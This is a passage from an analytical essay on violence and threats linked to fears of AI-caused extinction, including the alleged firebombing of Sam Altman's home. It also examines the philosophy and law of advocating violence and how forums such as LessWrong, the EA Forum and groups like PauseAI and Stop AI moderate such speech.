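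Two days later, Kirchner disappeared from his apartment. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI offices and "murder people". City Journal reports that an emergency call described a man making threats near one of the offices, and that it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed a court hearing in the trespass case.

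Nobody attacked OpenAI that day. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and no court has tested the account of what he said or did. If Stop AI's version is right, a committed activist who believed that AI would kill everyone moved from peaceful protest towards violence, and his colleagues refused him the money and made their fears public.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home and set an exterior gate on fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

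The clearest evidence of a motive is a document that police say Moreno-Gama was carrying. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) states that the document opposed AI and called for killing AI executives and investors. According to the criminal complaint, it also discussed humanity's "impending extinction". If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he advocated private violence as well as allegedly committing it.

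He faces two separate prosecutions:

| Court | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Eight, including two of attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of an incendiary device | 19 years to life |
| Federal | Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

Moreno-Gama is charged with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard at the house. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that a judge ordered him to stay in custody until trial. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

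In April, his public defender, Diamond Ward, gave a very different explanation for his behaviour, saying that he has autism and had been in an "acute mental health crisis" (Fox News, *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*). His parents also described such a crisis, according to SFist (2026), and the judge granted a request for an evaluation. In June, his lawyers were seeking diversion, under which a California court can order treatment and suspend the prosecution.

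The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion. But in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

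Each side has an interest in its own explanation, since prosecutors need to prove intent and a defence lawyer has reason to stress illness. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". The two accounts are compatible, because people with psychosis can make plans, and their delusions often draw on ideas they have encountered. Ward herself says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger from AI. His fear of AI could have shaped what he did during a crisis, even if it would not have made a healthy person do it.

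Ideas from outside the AI-risk communities may also have mattered. The terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano writes in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested in a podcast interview that people do the same to other chief executives. If these reports are accurate, his grievance came from warnings about extinction, but he was also following the example of a widely celebrated killing in a different industry.

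Investigators have also considered whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if he had an accomplice who shared his aims, illness would explain less of the attack.

### The second incident at Altman's home

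Dee writes in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists* that two nights after the firebombing, two people aged 23 and 25 allegedly fired at the same house from a car. Police arrested them on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, an offence that does not require intent to hit anyone.

Nobody has established that they had a motive connected with AI or any link to Moreno-Gama. The two attacks on the AI executive came within three days, but the only known connection between them is the address. Until there is evidence of an AI-related motive, the shooting should not count as evidence about what people who fear AI will do.

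### The "Zizian" killings

Critics also cite a small group that the press calls the Zizians, after the blogger Ziz LaSota. Several members had spent time in the community around LessWrong and MIRI, and LaSota had been drawn there partly by concern about AI. By 2019, LaSota had fallen out with those organisations and was protesting against them. LaSota's writings combined militant veganism with unusual theories about the brain and about never giving in to threats.

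Investigators and reporters have linked the group to six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025. The dead include a California landlord in a long dispute with tenants from the group; one associate's parents, in Pennsylvania; and a border patrol agent who died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. The other two were associates of the group. In 2025, prosecutors charged one associate with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent.

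Belief in AI risk is part of the group's history, but it does not explain the choice of victims. None of them was building AI, and no one could have expected killing a landlord or a border agent to delay it. The case gives some support to a different worry, that a small, isolated group can use elaborate reasoning to justify ignoring ordinary morality. Any community that encourages people to follow arguments to strange conclusions should take that risk seriously.

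### How the organisations responded

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) all condemned the April attack. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day, Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and urged the authorities to hold whoever was responsible to account.

Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. The group said he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

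Goldman reports one message, from December 2025, in which he wrote that it was time to "actually act". That looks like a warning sign after a firebombing, but campaigners use such phrases constantly, and somebody organising a march could have written the same words. A rule that flagged this message would also flag a great many harmless ones.

Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again. The rule kept advocacy of violence off the forum, but if he was already considering an attack, it did not dissuade him and may have ended the only conversation in which someone could have tried to.

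Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama's case neither confirms nor refutes this, because he had found two peaceful movements but barely taken part in either.

### What threat analysts make of it

Lubrano sees the firebombing as part of a slow rise in anti-technology violence over about fifteen years. Around the time of the firebombing, somebody shot at a home in Indianapolis in an apparent dispute over a data centre, and an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities in France, cutting power to arms factories. Police in Rome detained a man accused of planning attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber". Earlier in 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe caused a power cut in Berlin.

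Few of these people seem to have been trying to prevent human extinction. Lubrano uses "anti-technology extremism" for views whose final goal is to eradicate technology, which their followers see as a single oppressive machine. Most people who fear superhuman AI instead want to stop or pause one kind of research, and many otherwise like technology. The Soufan Center finds that much anti-AI commentary is about the concentration of wealth, lost jobs, electricity prices and the environment. Even if nobody worried about extinction, AI would still have angry opponents, and probably some violent ones.

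Veilleux-Lepage treats fear of extinction as a distinct route to violence. Unlike other grievances, which are about harm that has already happened, such as losing a job, it concerns a future harm, so its power to move people depends on whether they find the threat credible and think it cannot be prevented lawfully. He suggests that Moreno-Gama may be an example, if the allegations are true. He also considers the possibility that a disillusioned AI researcher might turn to sabotage, but notes that there is no documented case of one committing or even planning political violence.

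His article proposes a theory of how violence might arise and does not claim to predict how much there will be. He acknowledges the difficulty that hundreds of millions of people have grievances of the kind he describes, while fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. He answers that such grievances are necessary for this violence but not sufficient. Even if he is right, most of the explanation still lies in whatever distinguishes the few attackers from everyone else.

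Both researchers warn governments against treating peaceful critics of AI as extremists. If people turn to violence when they think lawful politics is closed to them, then surveilling campaigners and dismissing their concerns could produce more violence. Lubrano told Goldman that people can easily conflate violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He recommends protecting likely targets better and engaging seriously with the peaceful majority.

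### How much a few cases can show

There are two relevant cases. In one, prosecutors allege that an attack had a motive connected with extinction, but the case had not gone to trial as of July 2026. The other was a threat scare that ended without an attack.

These cases are fairly good evidence that beliefs about AI can affect *whom* a violent person attacks. If nobody feared or resented AI, an attack on the head of an AI company by someone carrying a document about extinction would be extremely unlikely. So if the authorities are right about the document, even one such attack makes it hard to deny that these beliefs had some influence.

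Individual attacks are very poor evidence about whether belief in extinction risk makes people more violent overall. Suppose people with particular troubles would commit an average of one attack over some period, for one cause or another, and warnings about AI would raise that average to two. If attacks happen independently, the chance of seeing exactly one is about 37% without the warnings and 27% with them, so observing one attack barely helps distinguish the two situations.

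Researchers would also need to know how many believers there are. If ten million Americans thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and they killed at roughly the national rate of 5 murders per 100,000 people a year, they would commit about 500 murders a year for reasons unrelated to AI. It would then be unsurprising to find a believer among violent offenders. Researchers would learn more by comparing believers with otherwise similar people who do not share the belief, but nobody has done this.

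Kirchner helped to found Stop AI and Moreno-Gama visited its forum, which is a striking overlap for such a small group. Two men are too few to show whether the overlap comes from whom the group attracts, how it changes them, or chance. People already drawn to drastic action may seek out the most confrontational organisation they can find, and Stop AI's founders already wanted to break the law when Elmore expelled them from PauseAI.

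## Arguing for violence as distinct from committing it

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document that police say he was carrying, his argument for violence would need a justification separate from any for the attack.

An act could be right even though urging it in public is wrong, because a speaker cannot choose who listens. Suppose an engineer would be justified in wrecking a machine because she knows it is about to kill everyone. Instead, she publishes an appeal to wreck such machines. If ten readers act on it and only one picks the right machine, her appeal leads to nine unjustified attacks.

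An argument can also be worth hearing even if nothing it recommends is justified. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never hear their opinions challenged come to hold them as prejudices, without understanding the reasons for them. Someone who knows that violence is forbidden but not why will struggle to answer a frightened friend who has decided it is necessary.

The British Academy's *Should we ban dangerous speech?* reports that most political philosophers who write about dangerous speech think the right to free speech protects it, perhaps with some exceptions. Such speech can still be morally wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that people may need a legal right to say things they have a moral duty not to say, because governments could abuse the power to punish such speech.

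### Mill's corn dealer

Mill thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. But he thought the law could punish someone who expressed the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The speaker need not tell the mob to do anything, because in that setting expressing the opinion is enough to instigate harm. On one reading, the two cases differ because only the newspaper's readers have time to hear a reply.

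In 1858, the British government prosecuted publishers for defending tyrannicide, the killing of a tyrant by a private citizen. Mill replied that people should be free to defend any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, however immoral others think it. He accepted that instigating a particular killing could deserve punishment, but only if somebody then acted and the instigation had probably contributed. This test is stricter than the one in his corn-dealer example, which does not seem to require that the mob attack anyone. It would also stop the police from using the law against instigators to prevent a first attack.

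An online post can resemble either the newspaper or the speech to the mob. People have plenty of time to reply to a long essay, though an angry reader may never see the replies. They have almost no time to reply to a message sent to a chat group whose members are already on their way to somebody's house.

### The speaker's share of responsibility

It is unclear how much blame a speaker deserves when a listener freely chooses to act. In 1972, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that governments may not restrict speech just because it might persuade people that a harmful act is worth doing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his view is that a person who persuades someone to rob a bank only helps them see reasons for doing it, while a person who orders, threatens, pays or equips the robber changes what reasons the robber has, and so the law may punish that person. One question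 in the notes is whether the persuader is really less responsible than the getaway driver.

Scanlon's argument relied on respect for people's ability to think for themselves. Robert Amdur objected in 1980 that people who think for themselves also don't want to be murdered by someone a speaker has incited. By then Scanlon had softened his view and treated autonomy as an interest for governments to promote, not as an inviolable right.

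The idea that people think for themselves may be more useful for assigning blame. In *Intellectual Agency and Responsibility for Belief in Free Speech Theory* (2013), the philosopher Robert Simpson imagines a place where "he ought to be shot" just means that somebody is foolish and annoying. A speaker says it about a man, and a listener, to her horror, takes her literally and shoots him. The man would be unhurt if she had kept quiet, but she could reasonably expect the listener to think for himself. A causal link is therefore not enough for blame, which is also a problem for accusations of stochastic terrorism. Simpson thinks people have much less control over their beliefs than Scanlon assumed, but can still be answerable for them.

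Unlike Ann, someone who sincerely urges a killing wants the listener to carry it out. The listener's responsibility does not reduce the speaker's, just as an arsonist's guilt does not excuse the landlord who hired him. In *Setting Fire to Reason*, Howard (2026) uses incitement as his main example of how moral duties limit the right to free speech. He treats how the law should enforce those limits as a further, more complex question, partly because governments may abuse their power.

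### Secrecy in consequentialism

If only results matter, doing something and recommending it must be judged separately, because each has its own results. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, even when it would be wrong to advocate it openly.

He compared celibacy with lying. Humanity would die out if everyone were celibate, but society can safely let anyone choose celibacy because most people will still want to marry. Letting people lie whenever they want is not safe, because they avoid lying partly out of a belief that it is wrong, and that belief would fade if everyone accepted the exceptions. The same is true of killing, so a utilitarian who thought one killing was justified would have a reason not to say so.

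Sidgwick found a similar pattern in common opinions about rebellion. People think rebellions are sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist them and severely punish the leaders of those that fail, since otherwise too many people would rebel without good reason. He thought this deterrent works only if many people condemn rebels as wrong, not just unlucky. It may therefore be best for one person to do something and for everyone else to blame them for it.

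Although he published this doctrine in a book, he added that utilitarians should keep it fairly secret too. But he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that approving a breach of a useful rule would do no harm.

Sidgwick held that, on utilitarian grounds, some acts are right only if done in secret. Bernard Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its followers to colonial officials who keep one morality for themselves and teach another to the people they rule. *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick, arguing that consequentialism does have this implication, and that this helps to explain why people can accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications.

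Charity is a harmless example. Suppose everyone ought to give away half their income. If a campaign for that persuaded one person in 50, it would raise 1% of the public's income. A campaign for 10% that persuaded one person in five would raise 2%, so a utilitarian should ask for less than they think people ought to give.

Critics say that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to one another. *Publicity in Morality* (Hooker, 2010) defends this requirement, which John Rawls traced to Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if openly declaring the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. He thought rebellion failed this test because would-be rebels have to hide their plans.

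Police also hide the time of a raid, but the law that authorises raids is public. A private attacker has no such law and would have to defend a principle like "anyone may attack people they judge dangerous enough", which hardly anybody would accept as a public rule.

A consequentialist can reply that a theory may be true even if teaching it does harm. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, describes such theories as separating what the evidence supports from what people morally ought to believe. The publicity requirement therefore doesn't refute act consequentialism, but it does show that secret exceptions to the rule against killing are seriously dangerous, because nobody else can check the reasoning behind them.

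### Could a public rejection of violence be a cover?

A consequentialist who secretly favoured violence might condemn it in public, so outsiders may wonder how far to trust the condemnation. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a group's leaders secretly favour violence. If the leaders would condemn violence equally firmly either way, their condemnation should not change that estimate.

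Singer has faced this kind of suspicion. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why Singer now recommends giving only about 10% of income after once demanding much more. He suspects that Singer is hiding what utilitarianism requires to avoid putting people off, and cites the paper on secrecy as support. Because that paper defends concealment in principle, it is difficult for Singer to prove that he isn't practising it.

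Many members of AI-risk communities are consequentialists, and someone claimed on LessWrong in 2012 that even a good crime should not be discussed online. This makes it harder to treat members' silence as disagreement with violence.

One reply is that people trying to prevent extinction have more need than most to be open about their reasoning. They want rival governments to sign a treaty and believe one another's reports, and few governments would take advice from a movement they suspected of hiding a willingness to kill. Secrecy would also stop other people from finding the mistakes in an argument, and their scrutiny is the best protection against the unilateralist's curse. If the stakes are as high as these communities believe, both harms would be very serious.

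This reply gives them a strong motive to be honest, but it cannot prove that they are. Actions that secret supporters of violence would be less likely to take are better evidence. If secret supporters would be half as likely as sincere opponents to report a dangerous colleague, seeing the leaders report one should lower the estimate from 5% to about 2.6%. Stop AI provided this kind of evidence when it made its fears about Kirchner public. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* also suggests that he does not hide unpopular views about force, although someone could be frank about airstrikes and secretive about something else.

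Outsiders can also judge an argument without trusting the person who makes it. For example, the evidence that violent attacks turn the public against a cause is just as strong when the person citing it is insincere.

### From philosophy to coordination

Speech about violence ranges from abstract questions to practical plans. In the examples below, residents of an imaginary town fear that the mayor will ruin their gardens, and some are considering throwing custard pies at the mayor.

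| Kind of speech | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract philosophy | "Could it ever be right to throw a pie at an official?" | A question |
| Conditional claim | "If a pie were the only way to save every garden, throwing one would be right." | Conditions that would justify the act |
| Praise of a past act | "The baker who threw a pie at the last mayor was a hero." | An example to copy |
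| General call | "Gardeners should start throwing pies at officials." | A recommendation |
| Call against a named person | "Somebody should throw a pie at Mayor Plum." | A target |
| Coordination | "Bring a pie to the town hall at noon and I'll hold the door." | A plan and practical help |

The general call and the call against Mayor Plum are clearly advocacy. Coordination goes further, because the speaker is now taking part.

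The order is only a rough guide to danger. To people who already believe nothing else can save their gardens, the conditional claim is almost a call to act. But a speaker can also use a conditional claim to argue against its premise, as Williams did in his essay on anti-abortion violence. Praise for an attacker is also more likely to inspire imitation the day after an attack than a century later.

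### What the law punishes

American law protects most of these kinds of speech. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who told a filmed rally that there might have to be "some revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law punished mere advocacy as well as incitement to imminent lawless action. The Court distinguished teaching that violence is morally necessary from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action".

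Threats have less protection. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and had imagined her death in some of them. The Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously ignored a substantial risk that people would take his words as threats of violence. It overturned the judgment because Colorado had not had to show this. Incitement requires intent, because it is so close to legitimate political protest that a weaker standard could frighten protesters into silence.

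American law protects asking whether violence could ever be justified, claiming that it would be under certain conditions, and praising it. It also nearly always protects general calls for violence. A call to attack a specific person could be incitement if the speaker made it to an angry crowd at that person's door, or a threat if he sent it to that person. Coordinating an attack is usually a crime, such as conspiracy or aiding the attack.

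British law is much stricter. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would understand as encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. The attack need not be imminent, and prosecutors need not show that the statement encouraged anyone. Praise of a past attack can count if readers would infer that they should copy it. Terrorism can include serious damage to property or disruption of electronic systems, so a call to burn down an empty datacenter could qualify. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

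### What platforms must do

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires forums and social media services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including encouragement of terrorism. They must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering such content, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

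The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal speech. A service that hosts users' posts can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and does not act promptly. The service must let people report such content, explain removals to affected users, and alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But governments may not require services to monitor everything that users post. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks to society. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

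Both laws can apply to American forums with users in Britain or the EU. American law gives forums much more freedom. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private forum may delete speech that no court could punish. If it leaves the speech up, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects it from most civil claims over what its users wrote.

Philosophers disagree about whether platforms have a moral duty to respect their users' free speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one view compares platforms to newspapers, which may publish what they like, and another treats them as public forums. The newspaper comparison is more convincing for a small specialist forum than for a giant social network, because a user banned from the forum can easily publish the same argument elsewhere.

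## The rules that forums and activist groups have set

LessWrong's first rule about violence followed a single incident. In December 2012, a user published a post that discussed violence against specific, living people, and withdrew it after others criticised it. Yudkowsky then proposed a rule for similar posts in future.

### The 2012 proposal

Administrators would be allowed to delete anything that "advocates or 'asks about' violence against sufficiently identifiable real people or groups". They could also delete replies that repeated enough detail for readers to picture the violence. Aliens and the imaginary people in trolley problems would not count as identifiable. A broader clause would also cover proposals to break laws that are actually enforced against middle-class people, such as laws against kidnapping but not marijuana.

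Yudkowsky argued that talking about such violence makes it more likely and makes LessWrong look bad, and that many other message boards delete criminal proposals without coming to any harm. He also argued that discussing a proposed crime has negative expected value. If the crime is a bad idea, the discussion promotes it, and even if it is a good idea, discussing it on the public internet does more harm than good, because a competent criminal would not announce a crime in advance.

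One user objected that people discuss plans because they don't yet know whether the plans are good. If ten readers have privately concluded that an attack would help, the user argued, a public argument that changes eight of their minds does good unless it wins over at least eight others. Another user asked whether Yudkowsky's reasoning would also rule out playing devil's advocate. The reply was that it depends on how someone writes. A critic of utilitarianism can say that the theory seems to recommend robbing banks and giving the money to charity, but should not add that a particular bank in Missouri looks easy to rob.

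A user asked whether the rule would cover a discussion of using "all means necessary" to make an AI researcher withhold work from the military, and Yudkowsky said it would. He complained that critics kept claiming his institute's ideas implied violence against AI researchers, although nobody at the institute had raised it even as a hypothetical. He thought the critics themselves were spreading the idea, and he wanted a policy he could cite in reply.

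A user doubted that the policy would convince anyone, and gave the example of a blogger whose posts might be anti-Semitic and a commenter who responds by calling for the murder of Jews. The blogger would give better evidence of good intentions by leaving the comment up and explaining why it is wrong than by silently deleting it. This is a strong objection to relying on deletion alone, though a moderator could also delete a comment and publicly explain why.

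### What users objected to

Many users objected less to the rule than to the emphasis on reputation. One wrote that it was alarming if the main reasons Yudkowsky could give against violence were that it brought bad publicity and that discussing it in public was foolish. Another suggested a rule that simply said members do not contemplate violence against identifiable people because decent people don't do that.

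The proposal had drawbacks even as public relations. A new rule might suggest that LessWrong had a problem with violent members. One user joked that people would now keep their criminal plans to the secret boards, and another pointed out that outsiders might not realise it was a joke. A student who had planned to give Yudkowsky's institute about $100 wrote that Yudkowsky's replies had put the donation in doubt. Someone else argued that once a forum deletes some posts, it endorses the ones it leaves up and takes on more legal responsibility for them. The legal part of that argument is weak in the United States, where Section 230 also protects forums that moderate.

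The wording caused more trouble. Users asked whether the rule covered:

- war, which kills far more people than the crimes it was aimed at
- revolution, which communists openly advocate, or a coup
- higher taxes and gun control, which would count as violence if private individuals imposed them
- abortion and euthanasia, which some people regard as killing
- blasphemy, which some countries punish severely

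Yudkowsky could have excluded most of these by limiting the rule to private violence, but the rule would still have covered revolutions and coups, which political philosophers have good reason to discuss.

One user asked what the rule would have banned 50, 100 and 250 years earlier. A defender of the rule said that an abolitionist group would have been right to stop a member from shouting in the town square about plans to free slaves. Someone answered that it would not have been foolish to argue that freeing slaves, even by force, was morally acceptable. The defender replied that the group might decide to make that argument, but that if each member decided alone, someone would be more likely to make it at the wrong time. This reasoning applies the unilateralist's curse to speech. It is a good reason not to announce a plan, but the proposed rule would also have let administrators delete the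 moral argument.

A user also objected that readers may think a censored argument is stronger than it is, because they assume nobody would bother to delete a bad one. The user thought the effect would depend on whether people dropped the subject or kept hinting at what they were not allowed to say.

Neither side had much evidence about whether talk leads to action. The closest example involved self-harm, and discussion had apparently both created the danger and reduced it. A commenter knew someone who had seriously considered acting on a hypothetical from an earlier LessWrong post before other people talked them out of it, at least for the time being.

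Critics also argued that the rule was unnecessary because the original poster had withdrawn the post voluntarily. The poster largely agreed, but suggested that if Yudkowsky wanted a rule, a bland sentence giving moderators discretion over posts that seem to advocate illegal activity would cause less alarm.

A poll in the thread asked whether administrators should be able to delete each of the two kinds of post. According to one commenter, a majority supported letting moderators delete advocacy of violence. Another complained that the questions lumped advocating violence together with asking about it, so anyone who wanted to ban only advocacy had no good answer. Yudkowsky gave the poll little weight because only some users read such threads and fewer vote. He admitted that what people told him at local gatherings influenced him more, perhaps for bad reasons. A user replied that gatherings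 in the San Francisco Bay Area were even less representative.

### The written deletion policy

Yudkowsky then wrote down the informal rules he had been using. The resulting policy allowed moderators to delete material but did not require them to. Like most forums' rules, it covered spam, harassment and the publication of personal information. More controversially, it also covered hypothetical violence against identifiable people, persistent trolls, people who kept replying to trolls, and any topic that the administrators had asked users to drop.

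The policy also allowed administrators to remove "information hazards", meaning information that can harm people who learn it or pass it on. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of repeating harmful things with a Pokémon episode whose flashing lights had sent 685 Japanese children to hospital. He wrote that most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Readers found that about 618 children had been taken to hospital within 40 minutes of the original broadcast, before the evening's news coverage. Yudkowsky said he would try to correct the claim.

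Some readers thought the policy was ordinary and sensible, including one who was happy for moderators to remove discussions of assassination. Others thought the discretionary clauses made the specific ones redundant, because administrators could delete whatever they liked. The owner of a comparable mailing list said it had run well for about ten years with no policy beyond removing spam and the occasional off-topic message. That is only one list, but it suggests a forum can discuss strange ideas without detailed rules.

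An anonymous member raised a problem that banning calls for violence can't solve. Suppose someone claims, without good grounds, that a button on your phone will set off a bomb, and bystanders knock you down to stop you pressing it. The person who made the claim is to blame, even though they never called for violence. The member thought this put a special responsibility on organisations that warn of existential risk. But the blame depends on whether the speaker had good grounds for the warning, as it does with accusations of stochastic terrorism.

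### LessWrong after the relaunch

LessWrong's *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use* date from when MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, ran the site. A new team relaunched it in 2017, and Oliver Habryka came to head its moderation. The team welcomed posts on almost any subject but controlled how many people would come across them. Each user has a personal blog on the site, and moderators choose which posts also appear on the front page. They sometimes hide comments on a heated or political discussion from the front page's feed so that it isn't the first thing newcomers see.

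The team still removed obvious spam and obvious criminal activity. It also reserved the right, "to a very limited degree", to remove material that seriously threatened the site's values, mission and culture. When a user asked what that meant, a team member said the team expected to use the power extremely rarely, but did not want to promise never to delete anything and then regret it. In most cases the team thought it could unlist a post instead, so that only people with a link would find it. Authors would always keep access to their own deleted writing.

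The team later became stricter about who could post. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* describes moderators reading many posts a day from new users and suggests that a first post should make its main point within about three sentences. According to LessWrong's *lw moderation* index, the team announced automatic rate limits in June 2023, which restrict how often users can post if votes from other users have given them low or falling scores. In August 2025, Habryka announced one user's ban in a long post that also set out his broader views on moderation and drew more than 400 comments.

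These measures affected advocacy of violence, though they did not single it out. A newcomer's post arguing for an attack has to pass a moderator's review, and an established user whose comments others vote down soon loses the ability to post often. By 2026, the team's policy was to leave general advocacy of violence up so that others could answer it, nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky had proposed in 2012.

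### The Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum moved towards a broader ban on advocating harm. Its earlier guide, *How to use the Forum*, discouraged "materials advocating major harm or illegal activities" and said moderators might delete them. Lizka's later *Guide to norms on the Forum* also covers material "that may be easily perceived as such" and threats of violence. Moderators may delete or edit a post, and may ban its author. They tell authors when they remove something, and anyone can appeal a decision.

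The added words make a post's acceptability depend partly on how other people might read it. Moderators once banned a user for a month for a post that asked whether murdering a meat-eater could be considered ethical. They had rejected the post before it appeared, so other users could not read it. Several users protested that the question was hypothetical, and three moderation team members who had not made the original decision reviewed it.

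All three thought the rule made sense, but they disagreed about whether the post had broken it. One thought the post was acceptable because it did not call on anyone to act. The other two thought that framing the idea as a philosophical question made no difference, but they disagreed about whether the penalty should be a ban or a warning. They said the post differed from earlier discussions of whether to donate to save the lives of people who will go on to eat meat, because those did not ask about actively killing anyone.

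The reviewers replaced the ban with a warning and limited the user to one post a week and one comment every three days until the ban would have ended. The limit had more to do with the user's record than with the question. The user had published many posts the moderators considered poor and had apparently lied about having a second account.

Users kept arguing after the decision. One critic said that moral philosophers constantly ask whom it would be right to kill to save others, and that effective altruism itself grew out of uncomfortable questions. The critic warned that a movement that bans such questions may fail to notice its own mistakes. Another user wanted a clear ban on hypotheticals about murdering recognisable kinds of people, because moderators could not fairly decide which groups were acceptable targets. This user argued that people could make most of the same philosophical points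 with non-violent examples, such as letting someone drown. A third asked whether such a ban would also cover debate about the death penalty.

A clear ban would be easier to apply consistently, but the phrase "recognisable kinds of people" is less precise than it sounds. The banned user asked about killing people who eat meat. Most people do, so the question covered almost anyone. A threat to a named person would have been far more dangerous, and moderators could forbid such threats while still allowing the question.

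In another case, brook announced a month-long ban for "promoting violence". A user who had read the banned person's public comments objected that the comments did not urge anyone to do anything. In them, the banned person had said they would want people who did a certain hypothetical thing to face violence, and would feel the urge to use it. The user did not defend the comments or oppose the ban, and acknowledged that a deleted comment or private message might explain it. But publicly accusing someone of promoting violence is serious, and a moderator could have described the comments more accurately as expressing violent feelings.

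### Activist groups

Activist groups have stricter rules than either forum, partly because the public assumes that a placard at a protest represents the whole group's views. PauseAI US described its rules in a statement that circulated alongside WIRED's November 2025 report on the threat scare at OpenAI. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check signs before a protest and reject some, such as those that show blood. They also forbid figurative or exaggerated language that someone could mistake for a threat. They plan protests in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement.

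PauseAI, the international organisation, asks people on all its platforms to be respectful and act in good faith. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written after the attacks on Altman's home, calls violence morally wrong as well as contrary to the group's aims. It also rejects personal attacks as unethical, whether or not they would help the campaign. Moderators on PauseAI's Discord server can warn users even about ambiguous messages, as they did with Moreno-Gama.

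Stop AI organises illegal blockades but commits its members to nonviolence. In November 2025 it expelled Kirchner, one of its founders, under this rule. It also told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety and warned security staff at the major AI companies. Its public statement ended with a message to Kirchner that included "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader thought this message was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear that Kirchner would attack them.

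Strict rules hamper these groups less than they would a discussion forum. A protest group can turn away a bloody placard without missing an argument it needs to hear, but a forum that bans a question also keeps its members from discussing the answers.

| Forum or group | What the rule bans | Who decides | What happens to the post or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2012 proposal | Advocating or "asking about" violence against identifiable people | Administrators | They may delete the post and replies that repeat its details |
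| LessWrong after the relaunch | Obvious criminal activity and, rarely, serious threats to the site's mission | The site's team | The team removes or unlists the post, but the author can still read it |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Threats, and material that advocates major harm or could easily seem to | Moderators, subject to appeal | They may delete or edit the post and ban or limit the author |
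| PauseAI US | Violence, lawbreaking, and signs or language that could seem threatening | Organisers | They turn the sign away |
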